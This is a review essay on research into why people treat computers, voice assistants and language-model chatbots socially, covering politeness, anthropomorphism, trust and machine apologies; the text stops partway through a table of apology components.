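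In *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 people about the voice assistants they already lived with, such as Alexa, using questions adapted from a scale that measures how close two people have become. Users who reported a more developed relationship with their assistant also trusted it more and saw it as more human. The survey can't show which of these came first. Seymour and Van Kleek had dropped the questions that most people in a pilot thought made no sense for a device, such as those about exchanging tokens of affection. This was reasonable for a questionnaire, but it left out some of the ways in which a relationship with a device differs most from one with a person.

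### Machines compared with people

The Stanford politeness experiments had no human partners for comparison, but some other studies have had real or supposed ones. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students discuss the desert survival problem by typing to a partner. They told some that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room, but everyone got replies from the same script.

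Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote more, 34.9 words per comment against 27.9, and spent more time on it. The difference was bigger for remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, jokes at their own expense or "What do you think?" Students made an average of 11.9 of these to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed program, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Two readers who didn't know what the students had been told guessed from the transcripts who thought they were talking to a person, and were right 79 per cent of the time. Still, students who thought they were typing to a program made a few such remarks.

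Morkes, Kernal and Nass had found something similar in a 1998 experiment described by Johnson and Gardner. People made as many jokes to a computer as to a supposed person and thought it equally funny, but they laughed more and were more sociable when they believed a person was there. Nass's own later work therefore supports the weaker version of the claim. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, found that labelling a job interviewer as human or computer changed how people responded to it, but not their stated impressions of it.

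The largest comparison is a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, which combined 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, people dealt with either a machine or a human partner who performed the same task equally well. Some of the "machines" were robots or chatbots, and others were hidden people or written descriptions. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in responses using a version of d that corrects for small samples.

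People behaved less generously toward machines than toward humans, by 0.65 standard deviations, for instance sharing less money in a game where one player decides how to divide it. They also showed less moral concern, including less guilt (0.38), found machines less likeable (0.35), and were less inclined to see them as acting on intentions (0.71). But they relied on machines about as much as on people in risky decisions, shared about as much personal information with them, and adapted to them about as much, for example by taking their advice. The gaps here were between 0 and 0.03.

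The result for self-disclosure fits Moon's finding that people exchange confidences with computers. The result for reliance is weaker evidence for CASA, since people rely on lifts and cash machines without treating them socially. Polite white lies seem closest to kindness and moral concern, where Zhou and colleagues found clear gaps. People tell these lies to spare someone's feelings, and most people don't think a desktop computer has feelings.

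Some of the gaps depended on whether participants had actually interacted with a machine. When they only read a description and imagined the encounter, they expected much less rapport, empathy and attention to their needs from a machine than from a person (a gap of 0.71). In live encounters that gap disappeared. This fits Reeves and Nass's view that people underestimate how socially they respond to machines.

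The effects also varied a lot around these averages. People liked machines less than humans when the two looked different (0.54), but not when they looked the same (0.06). They were more satisfied after playing or negotiating against a machine than against a human. Most of the studies involved a single encounter, so the meta-analysis offers little evidence on whether the gaps widen or narrow with familiarity. It also includes no studies of generative AI, because none that Zhou and colleagues found met their criteria.

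## Why people might respond socially to machines

A cook might thank her smart speaker for setting a pasta timer even though she knows it can't be pleased. Researchers disagree about whether people who do this are briefly fooled, acting out of habit or playing along, and so about what would make them stop.

### Old brains

Reeves and Nass explained the media equation through evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, they argued, anything that behaved like a person was a person, so humans never needed a way to check. In their view, people accept what seems real straight away and can reject it only by thinking about it afterwards. If this is right, the cook said "thanks" because a voice had done her a favour, before she could think about what the voice belonged to.

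Reeves and Nass tell a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who took her hand puppet Lamb Chop to a US congressional hearing on television violence. The puppet made a statement, and a senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" None of the senators laughed right away. They concluded that a puppet is close enough to a person to fool a brain that is busy with other things. But the senator may have been playing along, as most people do with puppets.

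An evolved response shouldn't fade with experience. A 2004 study fits this prediction, since experienced users responded to a computer's flattery. Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness experiment doesn't fit, unless modern desktops lack something in the NeXT computer that prompted the response.

People also respond differently to identical messages depending on whether they think a person or a program sent them. Under this explanation, people accept whatever seems real, so their responses should be the same. Shechtman and Horowitz's students made about four times as many sociable remarks when they thought a person was typing. *Virtual and real* (Reeves, 2023) cites similar experiments, in which people showed greater arousal and learned better when they merely believed that a real person controlled an on-screen character.

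The evolutionary explanation works better for reactions that take a second or less, such as flinching at an object that flies toward the camera. Reeves notes that touching a robot raises people's arousal, much as touching a person does. The explanation fits saying "thanks" less well, because evolution might give the cook a feeling that somebody is there, but her parents had to teach her what to say.

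### Habit

Nass and Moon explain social responses to computers mainly through learning. They borrowed the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her best-known experiment, a stranger asked people at a photocopier to let her copy a few pages first. They agreed about as often when she gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", as when she gave a real one. They were responding to the usual form of a request with a reason.

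Applied to machines, the idea is that a few social cues trigger a script, a remembered sequence of steps for a familiar situation such as ordering at a bar. People then follow the script and ignore cues that don't fit it. The cook asked for something, a voice confirmed it, and the next step was to say "thanks". Reeves and Nass's explanation implies that she briefly took the speaker for a person, whereas if she was acting out of habit, she never considered what it was.

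Habit can explain why some people respond more than others. Lombard and Xu cite a 2010 study by Lee in which flattery from a computer worked less well on analytical people than on intuitive ones, as we would expect if thinking interrupts a habitual response. Experienced users may respond to flattery more than beginners because they no longer pay close attention to the computer itself.

Nass and Moon also drew on results that have little to do with manners. People thought a television set labelled as a specialist provided better content than one labelled as a generalist, which Nass and Moon considered a premature judgement. This is good evidence that people judge by labels without checking, but not that they treat televisions as people, since they might choose a specialist running shoe over a general one for the same reason.

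The main difficulty is predicting when a script will start. Nass and Moon said that an object needs enough social cues, but not how many are enough. Lombard and Xu quote their admission that the theory "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Researchers can therefore always attribute a failed experiment to weak cues. Some people also visibly notice what they are doing. Fischer and colleagues observed in 2011 that some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they found the situation odd.

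### The people behind the machine

The cook probably didn't mean her "thanks" for the people who designed the speaker, though that would have made it easy to explain. In the Stanford politeness experiment, participants treated two machines differently even though they assumed that one person had programmed both. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the idea more directly. In one experiment everyone had an identical session, but the researchers told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded significantly differently, which should not have happened if people think of the programmer anyway. Another experiment replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on a network and again found a difference.

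These results show that users don't normally think consciously about a programmer. They might still vaguely sense that somebody is responsible for the machine, and the instructions could have made that sense more vivid. Evidence from voices is harder to explain this way. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, a 1993 paper by Nass and colleagues, reported that people treat different voices as distinct agents. Lombard and Xu describe another experiment from that year, in which Nass and Steuer varied both the voice and the computer it came from. Changing the voice had more effect than changing the computer on how accurate and fair people found an evaluation. A new voice doesn't imply a new programmer, so people seem to respond to whoever appears to be speaking.

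Paul Dourish was not satisfied with Reeves and Nass's answer to the programmer explanation. His review gives the example of someone who angrily throws a newspaper but is presumably angry with a journalist or a politician.

People may also find it easier to think of a company than a programmer. Hong and Sundar (2011) found that people using cloud services oriented themselves toward the service provider rather than the machine in front of them. This would help explain why moving people to another computer did not change how polite they were in the 2022 study. The cook would probably regard a second speaker in the bedroom as the same assistant.

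### Seeing a mind in the machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphize things they don't understand well by drawing on what they know best, which is other humans. In their theory, people do this more when they want to make sense of something uncertain or when they want company. A cook might treat her smart speaker as someone who listens because that helps her guess what it will do next, or because she is alone and wants company.

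Epley and colleagues' theory makes predictions that the habit explanation doesn't. Lonely people should thank their assistants more often than people with plenty of company, and an erratic assistant should get more social treatment than a reliable one. Social responses should also weaken as people learn how a machine works. The novelty hypothesis predicts a decline too, but on Epley and colleagues' theory an assistant that stayed unpredictable should keep attracting social responses for years. The theory fits the Stanford politeness result less well, because the tutor program did the same thing twelve times in a row and it seems unlikely that anyone wanted its company.

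Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism couldn't explain their results. They defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", and their participants denied holding such a belief. Epley and colleagues defined it more loosely, as a tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman things. People can have that tendency without consciously forming a belief, so the disagreement is partly about how to define anthropomorphism.

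Lee's 2010 experiments support an objection that doesn't depend on the definition. Adding cartoon characters to a computer made it more likeable and trustworthy but didn't make its flattery more effective. If flattery works because people see something humanlike in the computer, the characters should have strengthened its effect.

### Manners for machines

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, agree that people act mindlessly but think their habits have changed. In the 1990s, people could draw only on their experience with other people. Since then they have spent years using phones, chatbots and voice assistants, and they may have learned scripts that apply only to machines. The cook's "thanks" could come from such a script, used to show that she has finished with the speaker. She might say it in a clipped tone that she wouldn't use with a friend.

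This would explain Heyselaar's result without assuming that people have become less social toward machines. Her students had probably filled in many feedback forms on screens and could have applied that habit to both computers. It would also explain why people who type to a program make a few sociable remarks but omit most of those they would make to a person. Gambino and colleagues add that people who get used to dealing with machines could start treating each other like computers.

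The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't describe any particular script, and it presents identifying the scripts as the first step for researchers. It cites one study in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months, and another in which children's social responses to robots declined. A new script could explain either result, but a useful theory would have predicted which to expect.

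Lombard and Xu keep the idea that people apply human social rules to machines, but argue that the response depends on the strength of the machine's social cues. They distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism. When the cues are many and strong, people respond mindlessly and can hardly help it. When the cues are few and weak, people respond only if they deliberately imagine the machine as a person, as drivers do when they name their cars. A human-sounding voice is a strong cue, so the cook would have thanked her speaker without thinking. She should be less likely to thank it if its voice were obviously synthetic.

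The six-week exercise study fits this grading, since the response to a face grew while the response to text faded. Lee's cartoon characters don't fit it, and neither does Reeves and Nass's finding that a voice made people no more polite than text did. Lombard and Xu argue that treating machines differently from humans doesn't refute the theory, because people also treat strangers differently from friends. They even find "a subtle social element" in using a hammer. If using a hammer is partly social, social responses to computers are no longer surprising, and it is unclear what experimental result would count against the theory.

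### Playing along

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and Kerstin Fischer, who studies language and robots at the University of Southern Denmark, argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023) that people take a social robot to be a depiction of a social being, as a puppet is. In their view, people are neither fooled nor responding automatically. Clark and Fischer group Siri and Alexa with hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies because people can talk with all of these characters.

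Their account depends on the different ways people can look at a depiction. Someone in front of Michelangelo's *David* can see a block of marble, a statue of a man, or David preparing to fight Goliath, and can talk about any of these while pointing at the same object. Similarly, the cook can think of the device in the kitchen as something that produces sounds, of the sounds as a portrayal of someone speaking, or of the helpful character who speaks. She thanks the character, but she still knows about the device, and a minute later she can complain in front of it that it needs replacing.

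Clark and Fischer describe a woman's exchange with Smooth, a robot that served drinks to three Danish adults. When Smooth said "Cheers!" she raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and no drink. She then turned to her friends and spoke in Danish, which the robot hadn't used. That would have been rude in front of a person. Reeves and Nass's account explains the toast more easily than it explains how quickly she stopped being polite.

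Not everyone returns a robot's greeting. Clark and Fischer cite rates of 97 per cent for a humanoid robot that offered young people its hand, 78 per cent for a robot called Smooth in a concert-hall lobby and 40 per cent for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. They conclude that the response can't be automatic, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the machines and settings differed and an automatic response could depend on both.

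Differences between people who met the same machine are better evidence. In one study, the robot dog Aibo greeted people who were about to guide it along a route. One replied, "Okay, good, and how are you?" Another paused for two seconds and said, "Go straight." About half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and they were also more polite and made more small talk than the others. Clark and Fischer call people who join in "players". The cook is a player, while a neighbour who hears the same friendly voice but never thanks his speaker may be declining to play.

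The account can also explain answers that seem contradictory. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 people aged 9 to 15 spend fifteen minutes with a robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said it had feelings and 89 per cent said a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that participants were thinking of the character when they answered about feelings and of the machine when they answered about selling. Some may instead have been unsure what a robot is, since 38 per cent wouldn't say whether Robovie was alive.

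The depiction account gives the people behind the machine a new role, as the parties responsible for what it does. Clark and Fischer compare a robot to an employee who acts on behalf of a bakery. If she insults a customer, he blames her but holds the bakery legally responsible. Similarly, a student might blame a robot tutor for an error but hold the school or the manufacturer responsible. People could therefore address the machine without thinking of its makers and still know whom to ask for compensation. Someone whose assistant books the wrong train might accept an apology from the character and expect a refund from the company.

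Depiction explains people's responses to robots better than it explains the Stanford politeness result. The program called itself "this computer" and gave people hardly any character to imagine. Participants also insisted they hadn't adjusted their ratings, whereas people who play along with a puppet usually know they are doing it.

### The objections and the reply

In one of the commentaries published with Clark and Fischer's paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Reeves describes a cinema audience when realistic dinosaurs appear. Hearts pound and bodies tilt backward before anyone has interpreted the picture. Reeves calls these responses natural and distinguishes them from symbolic ones, in which people consider what the picture represents and who made it. He thinks that one interaction can involve both kinds, and that neither explains the other.

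Reeves has moved some way from the 1996 book, which treated thoughtful responses to media as exceptions that took effort. He now considers symbolic responses just as important as natural ones. On this view, the cook might say "thanks" automatically on most evenings and as a joke for her children on others.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that their account already includes fast reactions. A theatre audience has to imagine Hamlet stabbing Polonius the moment the actor moves, and nobody does that by slow reasoning. This answers the complaint that imagining a character takes too much thought well, but it makes their disagreement with Reeves harder to test, because a quick reaction now fits both views. They still differ from Reeves in claiming that people can understand a depiction and decline to take part.

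Other commentators prefer anthropomorphism as an explanation. Petersen and Almor point out that drivers beg or scold a car that won't start, although a car doesn't depict anybody. Clark and Fischer answer that this isn't a social interaction, since the car doesn't coordinate with the driver. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the driver talks to the car as if it could listen. People must have some other reason for talking to things, and the cook might have it too.

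Clark and Fischer's reply is stronger on the evidence for anthropomorphism, much of which comes from rating scales. In a 2008 study, Epley and colleagues asked people to rate how far each of several gadgets had intentions, free will or "a mind of its own". One was Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that its owner can program to give a hug. Clark and Fischer argue that people could only interpret such questions metaphorically, and would have said no if asked whether Pillow Mate literally had free will. They don't report testing this, though it would be easy to do. If they are right, high ratings show that people find it natural to talk about gadgets in this way, but tell us much less about what people believe.

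Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, object that Clark and Fischer switch between the philosophical claim that robots are depictions of social beings and the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. Only the psychological claim can explain why anyone thanks a smart speaker. It is also harder to check, because people may not know how they think of a robot. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that their reports may be incomplete or inaccurate.

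### Experiments that could separate the explanations

People may not be able to say why they thank a machine, so experiments have to vary the circumstances and record what people do. For example, researchers could give people a demanding task while they use a voice assistant for the first time. If saying "thanks" is an evolved reaction or a habit, distracted people should say it at least as often as others, because they have less attention to spare for remembering that the assistant is a machine. If people are playing along, distracted people should say it less often, because pretending takes attention. The test has to cover the first exchange, because Clark and Fischer hold that people who have become engaged with a character can stay engaged without further effort.

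An experiment in which people talk about the assistant in its presence would better separate playing along from the other explanations. After a pleasant session, an experimenter could ask participants what was wrong with the assistant, either beside it or out of its range. People who automatically treat it as a person should soften their criticism beside it, but people who are engaging with a character should be able to stop playing along and speak frankly, as the woman with the drink did. Unlike in the Stanford politeness experiment, a human would ask the question, so participants wouldn't have to give their answer to the machine.

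To test whether users are responding to the people behind the machine, researchers could vary the assistant's voice, the device and the company separately, then see which change makes users stop returning a favour. Fogg and Nass's colour-matching task would suit this because it measures effort. If users keep returning the favour when the voice and device change but the company stays the same, they are responding to the provider. If they do so only while the voice stays the same, they are responding to the apparent speaker. This second result would support both the habit and depiction explanations, so researchers would also need the distraction test to distinguish them.

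To test Epley and colleagues' theory, researchers would need an assistant that behaves erratically for some people and reliably for others, with the same voice and wording for both. More social behaviour toward the erratic one would support the theory, as long as the difference wasn't only in swearing. Loneliness is harder to study because lonely people may also talk to their assistants more, so researchers would have to compare how often people say "thanks" per request rather than per week.

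Experienced users of voice assistants could help researchers test whether people respond socially to machines because of learned scripts or because of novelty. Researchers could give these users an unfamiliar kind of machine, such as a talking robot. If the users have learned a general script for machines, they should be as curt with the robot as they are with their assistants. If novelty is what makes people treat a machine socially, they should be as polite to the robot as beginners are. Gambino and colleagues recommend following people over time, which would also show how such scripts develop.

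Any of these experiments could mislead if it used only one machine. Reeves and colleagues catalogued 342 social robots used in more than 1,000 studies, and Reeves thinks the robots probably differ from one another far more than people's responses to any one of them do. A result from a single friendly voice might depend more on that voice than on the reasons people thank machines. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a range of voices and devices before they could choose between the explanations.

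## How people treat chatbots built on language models

The NeXT computer in the Stanford politeness experiment gave every student the same text. A chatbot built on a language model writes a new reply to each message, fits its answers to the user, and calls itself "I". Many chatbots now also remember earlier conversations. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange in which a user mentions feeling anxious at parties. The chatbot replies that deep breaths have helped it too, and that when things get overwhelming, "I'll step outside for a few minutes to regroup."

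If social cues drive social responses, as Lombard and Xu argue, people should treat a chatbot like this far more socially than students treated the NeXT, and the old experiments understate the effect. But politeness to a chatbot can also have a practical purpose. Being nice to the tutor program achieved nothing, so manners were a plausible explanation for it, whereas chatbots act on what people type. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) quotes a user who wrote, "Great work thank you, great length!" The message is polite, but it also works as an instruction to keep the next answer about that long. Someone who thought of the chatbot purely as a tool would have a reason to write it, so counting every such message as a social response would overstate the effect.

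Memory makes the comparison harder still. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot with memory may respond differently in a user's 500th exchange than in the tenth, partly because of what the user has told it in between. Language models also adjust their tone to the user's politeness, so when a friendly person has a friendly conversation, it is hard to tell how much of the friendliness came from each side.

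Heyselaar's failure to find politeness toward a desktop computer in 2022 therefore doesn't settle how people treat chatbots. The best evidence on that comes from experiments with chatbots.

### Making a chatbot more humanlike

Ibrahim and colleagues first measured how humanlike chatbots already are. They listed 14 behaviours, including claims to have a body or feelings, empathy with the user and the use of "I". Then they had a language model play the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024, and had other models label the replies. The four chatbots behaved much alike. In each, only saying "I" and validating what the user had said appeared in more than half of the messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with only one question would miss them.

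The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They had 1,101 adults chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other few. On average, people rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 and the second 3.25 on a standard questionnaire about human-likeness. The published statistics imply that a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 71 per cent of the time.

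Participants also wrote a short paragraph describing their chatbot, and a program scored how well the wording would suit a person. This measure is more interesting because people weren't asked whether the chatbot seemed human. The typical description from the first group was about four times as likely to frame the chatbot as a person as to frame it as a thing, compared with three times for the second group. Ibrahim and colleagues report this difference as significant. But if their test statistic covers all 1,101 people, a description from the first group would score higher than one from the second in only about 52 per cent of pairings, which is too close to 50 per cent to be significant in a sample of that size. Either some descriptions are missing from the analysis or the effect is weaker than reported. The experiment also changed many of the chatbot's behaviours at once, so it can't show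 how much saying "I" contributes by itself.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested what people do as well as what they think. In their main experiment, 2,400 participants in six countries each chatted for four or five minutes with a version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, knowing that it was an AI. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's style and its sociability. In one style, the chatbot was called Alex (or a local equivalent) and had a human emoji, casual wording and an uneven typing speed. In the other, it had a robot emoji and gave prompt, neutral replies. The more sociable version showed warmth, asked friendly questions and adapted to the user's personality, while the less sociable version stuck to facts.

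The humanlike style alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39, about the sum of the two effects. People also wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the least (d = 0.25). This looks like a social response, since people in the 2003 desert survival study also wrote more when they believed their partner was human, but the more humanlike chatbot also wrote more, without being instructed to, and longer messages tend to draw longer replies.

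Afterwards everyone played a trust game with real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost exactly the same number (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect of 0.2. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people consider whether a chatbot is capable and shares their goals. Ratings of its competence and intelligence hadn't changed either.

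A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people held more than 2,000 chats with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Chatbots that were warmer or showed they understood the user's feelings got higher ratings for trust, closeness and human-likeness. Competence raised trust but made no difference to how human the chatbot seemed.

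The studies probably disagree about trust for two reasons. Kadambi's participants had about 17 chats each, so they could compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, whereas Schimmelpfennig's met only one version. Warmth also mattered more in Kadambi's study when the topic was personal, such as relationship advice, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately kept to harmless subjects. A warm manner may therefore increase trust in personal conversations but make no difference in everyday ones. However, Kadambi's evidence consists of ratings, whereas people in the trust game risked losing something.

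All three experiments used text. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues, 2025), which compared text with a neutral voice and an expressive one. The form of the conversation influenced how emotionally dependent people became on the chatbot and how problematic their use became. People who trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive at the outset grew more dependent. Dependence is a much more serious outcome than a rating of human-likeness, and studying it took weeks.

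### Machine, tool or companion

People also learn what a chatbot is from what others say about it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* by showing 470 American adults with no expertise in AI either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools and listed useful tasks, and the third presented them as companions that might connect with people. All three had the same narrator, graphics and introduction.

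Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. It raised ratings of intellectual capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but ratings of bodily ones stayed just above 1. To check whether people were only repeating the video, Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities it mentioned, and the difference remained.

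The five-minute companion video changed people's views a little, but they still rated a language model's emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. People who saw the machine or tool video gave ratings no lower than those who saw no video, which suggests that most people already think of a language model as roughly a machine or a tool.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people and then gave them factual questions with two possible answers. A fictitious chatbot called Theta gave advice on each question, some of it wrong and some of it internally inconsistent. The companion video again raised people's belief in the chatbot's mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how much people relied on its advice overall. People who had watched the machine video relied less on the inconsistent answers.

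Here people's beliefs changed but their behaviour stayed mostly the same, as Reeves and Nass would have expected. But relying on advice isn't a particularly social act. A better test would be whether people who had seen the companion video thanked Theta more often or were more reluctant to criticise it.

Beliefs about chatbots also depend on how researchers ask about them. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75 per cent rated the chatbot they had just used as conscious. When asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the same people mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned how the conversation flowed and more than a fifth mentioned the speed of the replies. This supports Clark and Fischer's suspicion that people interpret such rating scales loosely, since someone who rates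 a chatbot as conscious may only mean that it conversed well.

### Please, thank you and sorry

Surveys regularly find that most people who use AI are polite to it. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar in November, reported that some of them also apologise. In December 2024 Future, TechRadar's publisher, also found that 70 per cent of users were polite (TechRadar, *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*). The polling company Ipsos (2025) found that 67 per cent of 1,807 British adults who used such tools said they were "always" or "sometimes" polite to them.

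The share of users who say they are polite to AI depends heavily on the question's wording and on who answers. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43 per cent said they "regularly" say please or thank you, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) reported that the highest figure was 55.5 per cent, in the United Arab Emirates. Americans were among the least polite in that survey, but Talker Research found that 86 per cent of 2,000 American office workers who use AI say please and thank you to it. The training company TripleTen commissioned the Talker Research poll, which Miami Herald's *Why majority of office workers say 'please' to AI* covers.

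Saying "please" to a chatbot is a social response, but it doesn't by itself prove the media equation, partly because people give several reasons for their courtesy. In the Ipsos poll, 36 per cent thought that politeness made a helpful answer more likely, and a person who types "please" for that reason is using it to get a better result. Exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). One of the office workers said, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot", which is a concern about their own character. In Future's survey, 12 per cent were polite in case of a robot uprising.

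Some evidence suggests that people thank chatbots out of habit, the explanation that fits Nass and Moon's theory of mindlessness. In a survey of 1,500 British adults by the greeting-card company Moonpig, reported in IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026), 56 per cent said they often say "thank you" without meaning it. The survey also found that 23 per cent thanked chatbots, 26 per cent voice assistants and 27 per cent their satnav. If fluent conversation prompted politeness, many more people should have thanked chatbots than satnavs. However, chatbots may have come last only because fewer people use them, since the survey covered all adults, not just those who use chatbots.

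Unlike the other surveys, Moonpig's also asked how often respondents thank people. Eighty per cent always or often thank someone who holds a door open, and 78 per cent thank a waiter. The article's headline is misleading, because 49 per cent always thank a colleague for making tea, about twice the share who thank a chatbot. The questions weren't identical, and a company that sells thank-you cards has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the figures suggest that people are polite to chatbots, but less so than to other people.

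Surveys also test this theory poorly, because it concerns responses that people don't notice in themselves, and someone who reports saying "please" has noticed doing it. A better test would repeat the Stanford design with chatbots, asking some people to rate a chatbot in the same conversation and others on a separate form. Higher ratings in the conversation would show that people spare a machine's feelings even when they gain nothing by it.

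People's typed messages suggest they are less polite to chatbots than they report. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with the help of a chat assistant. A hidden person, not a language model, wrote the assistant's replies, but the assistant answered only when asked, as most chatbots do. Sixteen of the 30 users were what the researchers call hyper-efficient, typing messages like "next" and rarely saying please or thank you. Seven were consistently polite and tended to answer the assistant's apologies with phrases such as "no worries". Only one user said sorry, in the question "what is the quantity of it sorry?", and this was closer to correcting a sentence than to expressing regret.

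Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite a 2025 study by Lazebnik and colleagues in which people became less polite over the course of a conversation faster with AI than with other people. Their own study compared 15,881 real conversations with ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. They scored how closely each message matched the one before it in vocabulary, style and emotional tone, because people who get on tend to talk alike. Softening language such as hedges, thanks and apologies went with closer matching between people, but with less matching when ChatGPT used it. A chatbot's courtesy evidently doesn't have the effect that a person's does, although the comparison is rough because the people in the human conversations were chatting as equals, while many ChatGPT users want a job done.

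Rudeness is common too. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at one or insulted it. Williams, in *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, cites a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, in which more than half had sworn at one. Swearing is no clearer evidence that people treat chatbots as social actors than saying "please", since people also swear at printers. Insults aimed at a chatbot's intelligence or character would be stronger evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has made one unwritten social rule explicit. Since 12 November 2026 it has banned sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, though it still allows ordinary frustration, according to an October 2026 report in *Business Standard*.

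### Differences between users

The 30 cooks all used the same assistant, but they ranged from a person who thanked and complimented it throughout to people who barely wrote full sentences, so an average describes few of them. *The User-In-Context Framework* tries to organise the reasons for these differences. It places the user and the chatbot at the centre of several layers of influence. The closest layer is the purpose and setting of the conversation, such as whether it is private and whether the chatbot serves as a tool or a companion. The company's decisions about prices, rules and updates are further out, followed by the surrounding culture. Time affects every layer, as habits form and the chatbot's memory grows.

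In Schimmelpfennig's survey, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age until about fifty and then fell. Previous AI use made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots seem less human-like as people get used to them, though the survey didn't follow anyone over time.

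In the experiment that followed, a more humanlike chatbot made Brazilians more inclined to use AI again, trust it and see it as a friend. Japanese participants who got the humanlike style without the warmth were less inclined to do all three. These opposite reactions could help explain why the average effect on trust was zero. But each country had only about 100 people per version. Three humanlike versions, six outcomes and six countries make 108 comparisons, and about five of them should look significant by chance alone. The results for Brazil and Japan are worth testing in a larger study, but they are weak grounds for designing different chatbots for the two countries.

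The framework contains no new data, and it lists so many influences that almost any result would fit it. It is more useful as a warning about experiments. One of its examples is an unannounced update by the company, which can change how a relationship with a chatbot feels even though the user has done nothing different. The obvious way to improve on the one-hour experiments of the 1990s is to follow people for months, but the company may replace the model during that time.

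## How an apology from a machine repairs trust

If people apply human social rules to machines, an apology from a machine should have some of the same effects as an apology from a person. After an error, it should calm users and make them willing to rely on the machine again. Researchers call this restored willingness trust repair. They have mostly studied it with robots and on-screen agents that deliver scripted lines, and much of this work is older than today's assistants. Experiments with chatbots built on language models, such as *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), came later.

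*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews 85 articles from 2020 to 2023, 66 of which report research with human participants. The results often conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by an apology. Harland and colleagues therefore started by drawing twelve components of an apology from the literature on apologies between people.

### What goes into an apology

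Suppose that on Monday 7 December a woman asks her assistant to book a train for "next Friday". She means the 18th, and the assistant buys a ticket for the 11th. An apology with all twelve components would look like this:

| Component | What the assistant would say or do |
|---|---|
| Cue | "I'm sorry." |
| Affirmation | "I booked your train for the 11th instead of the 18th, so you can't use the ticket." |
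| Responsibility | "That was my mistake." |
| Explanation | "I took 'next Friday' to mean this coming Friday." |
| Moral admission | "It was wrong to spend your money without checking." |
| Regret | "I wish I had asked you first." |
| Reform | "From now on I'll show you the full date before I pay." |
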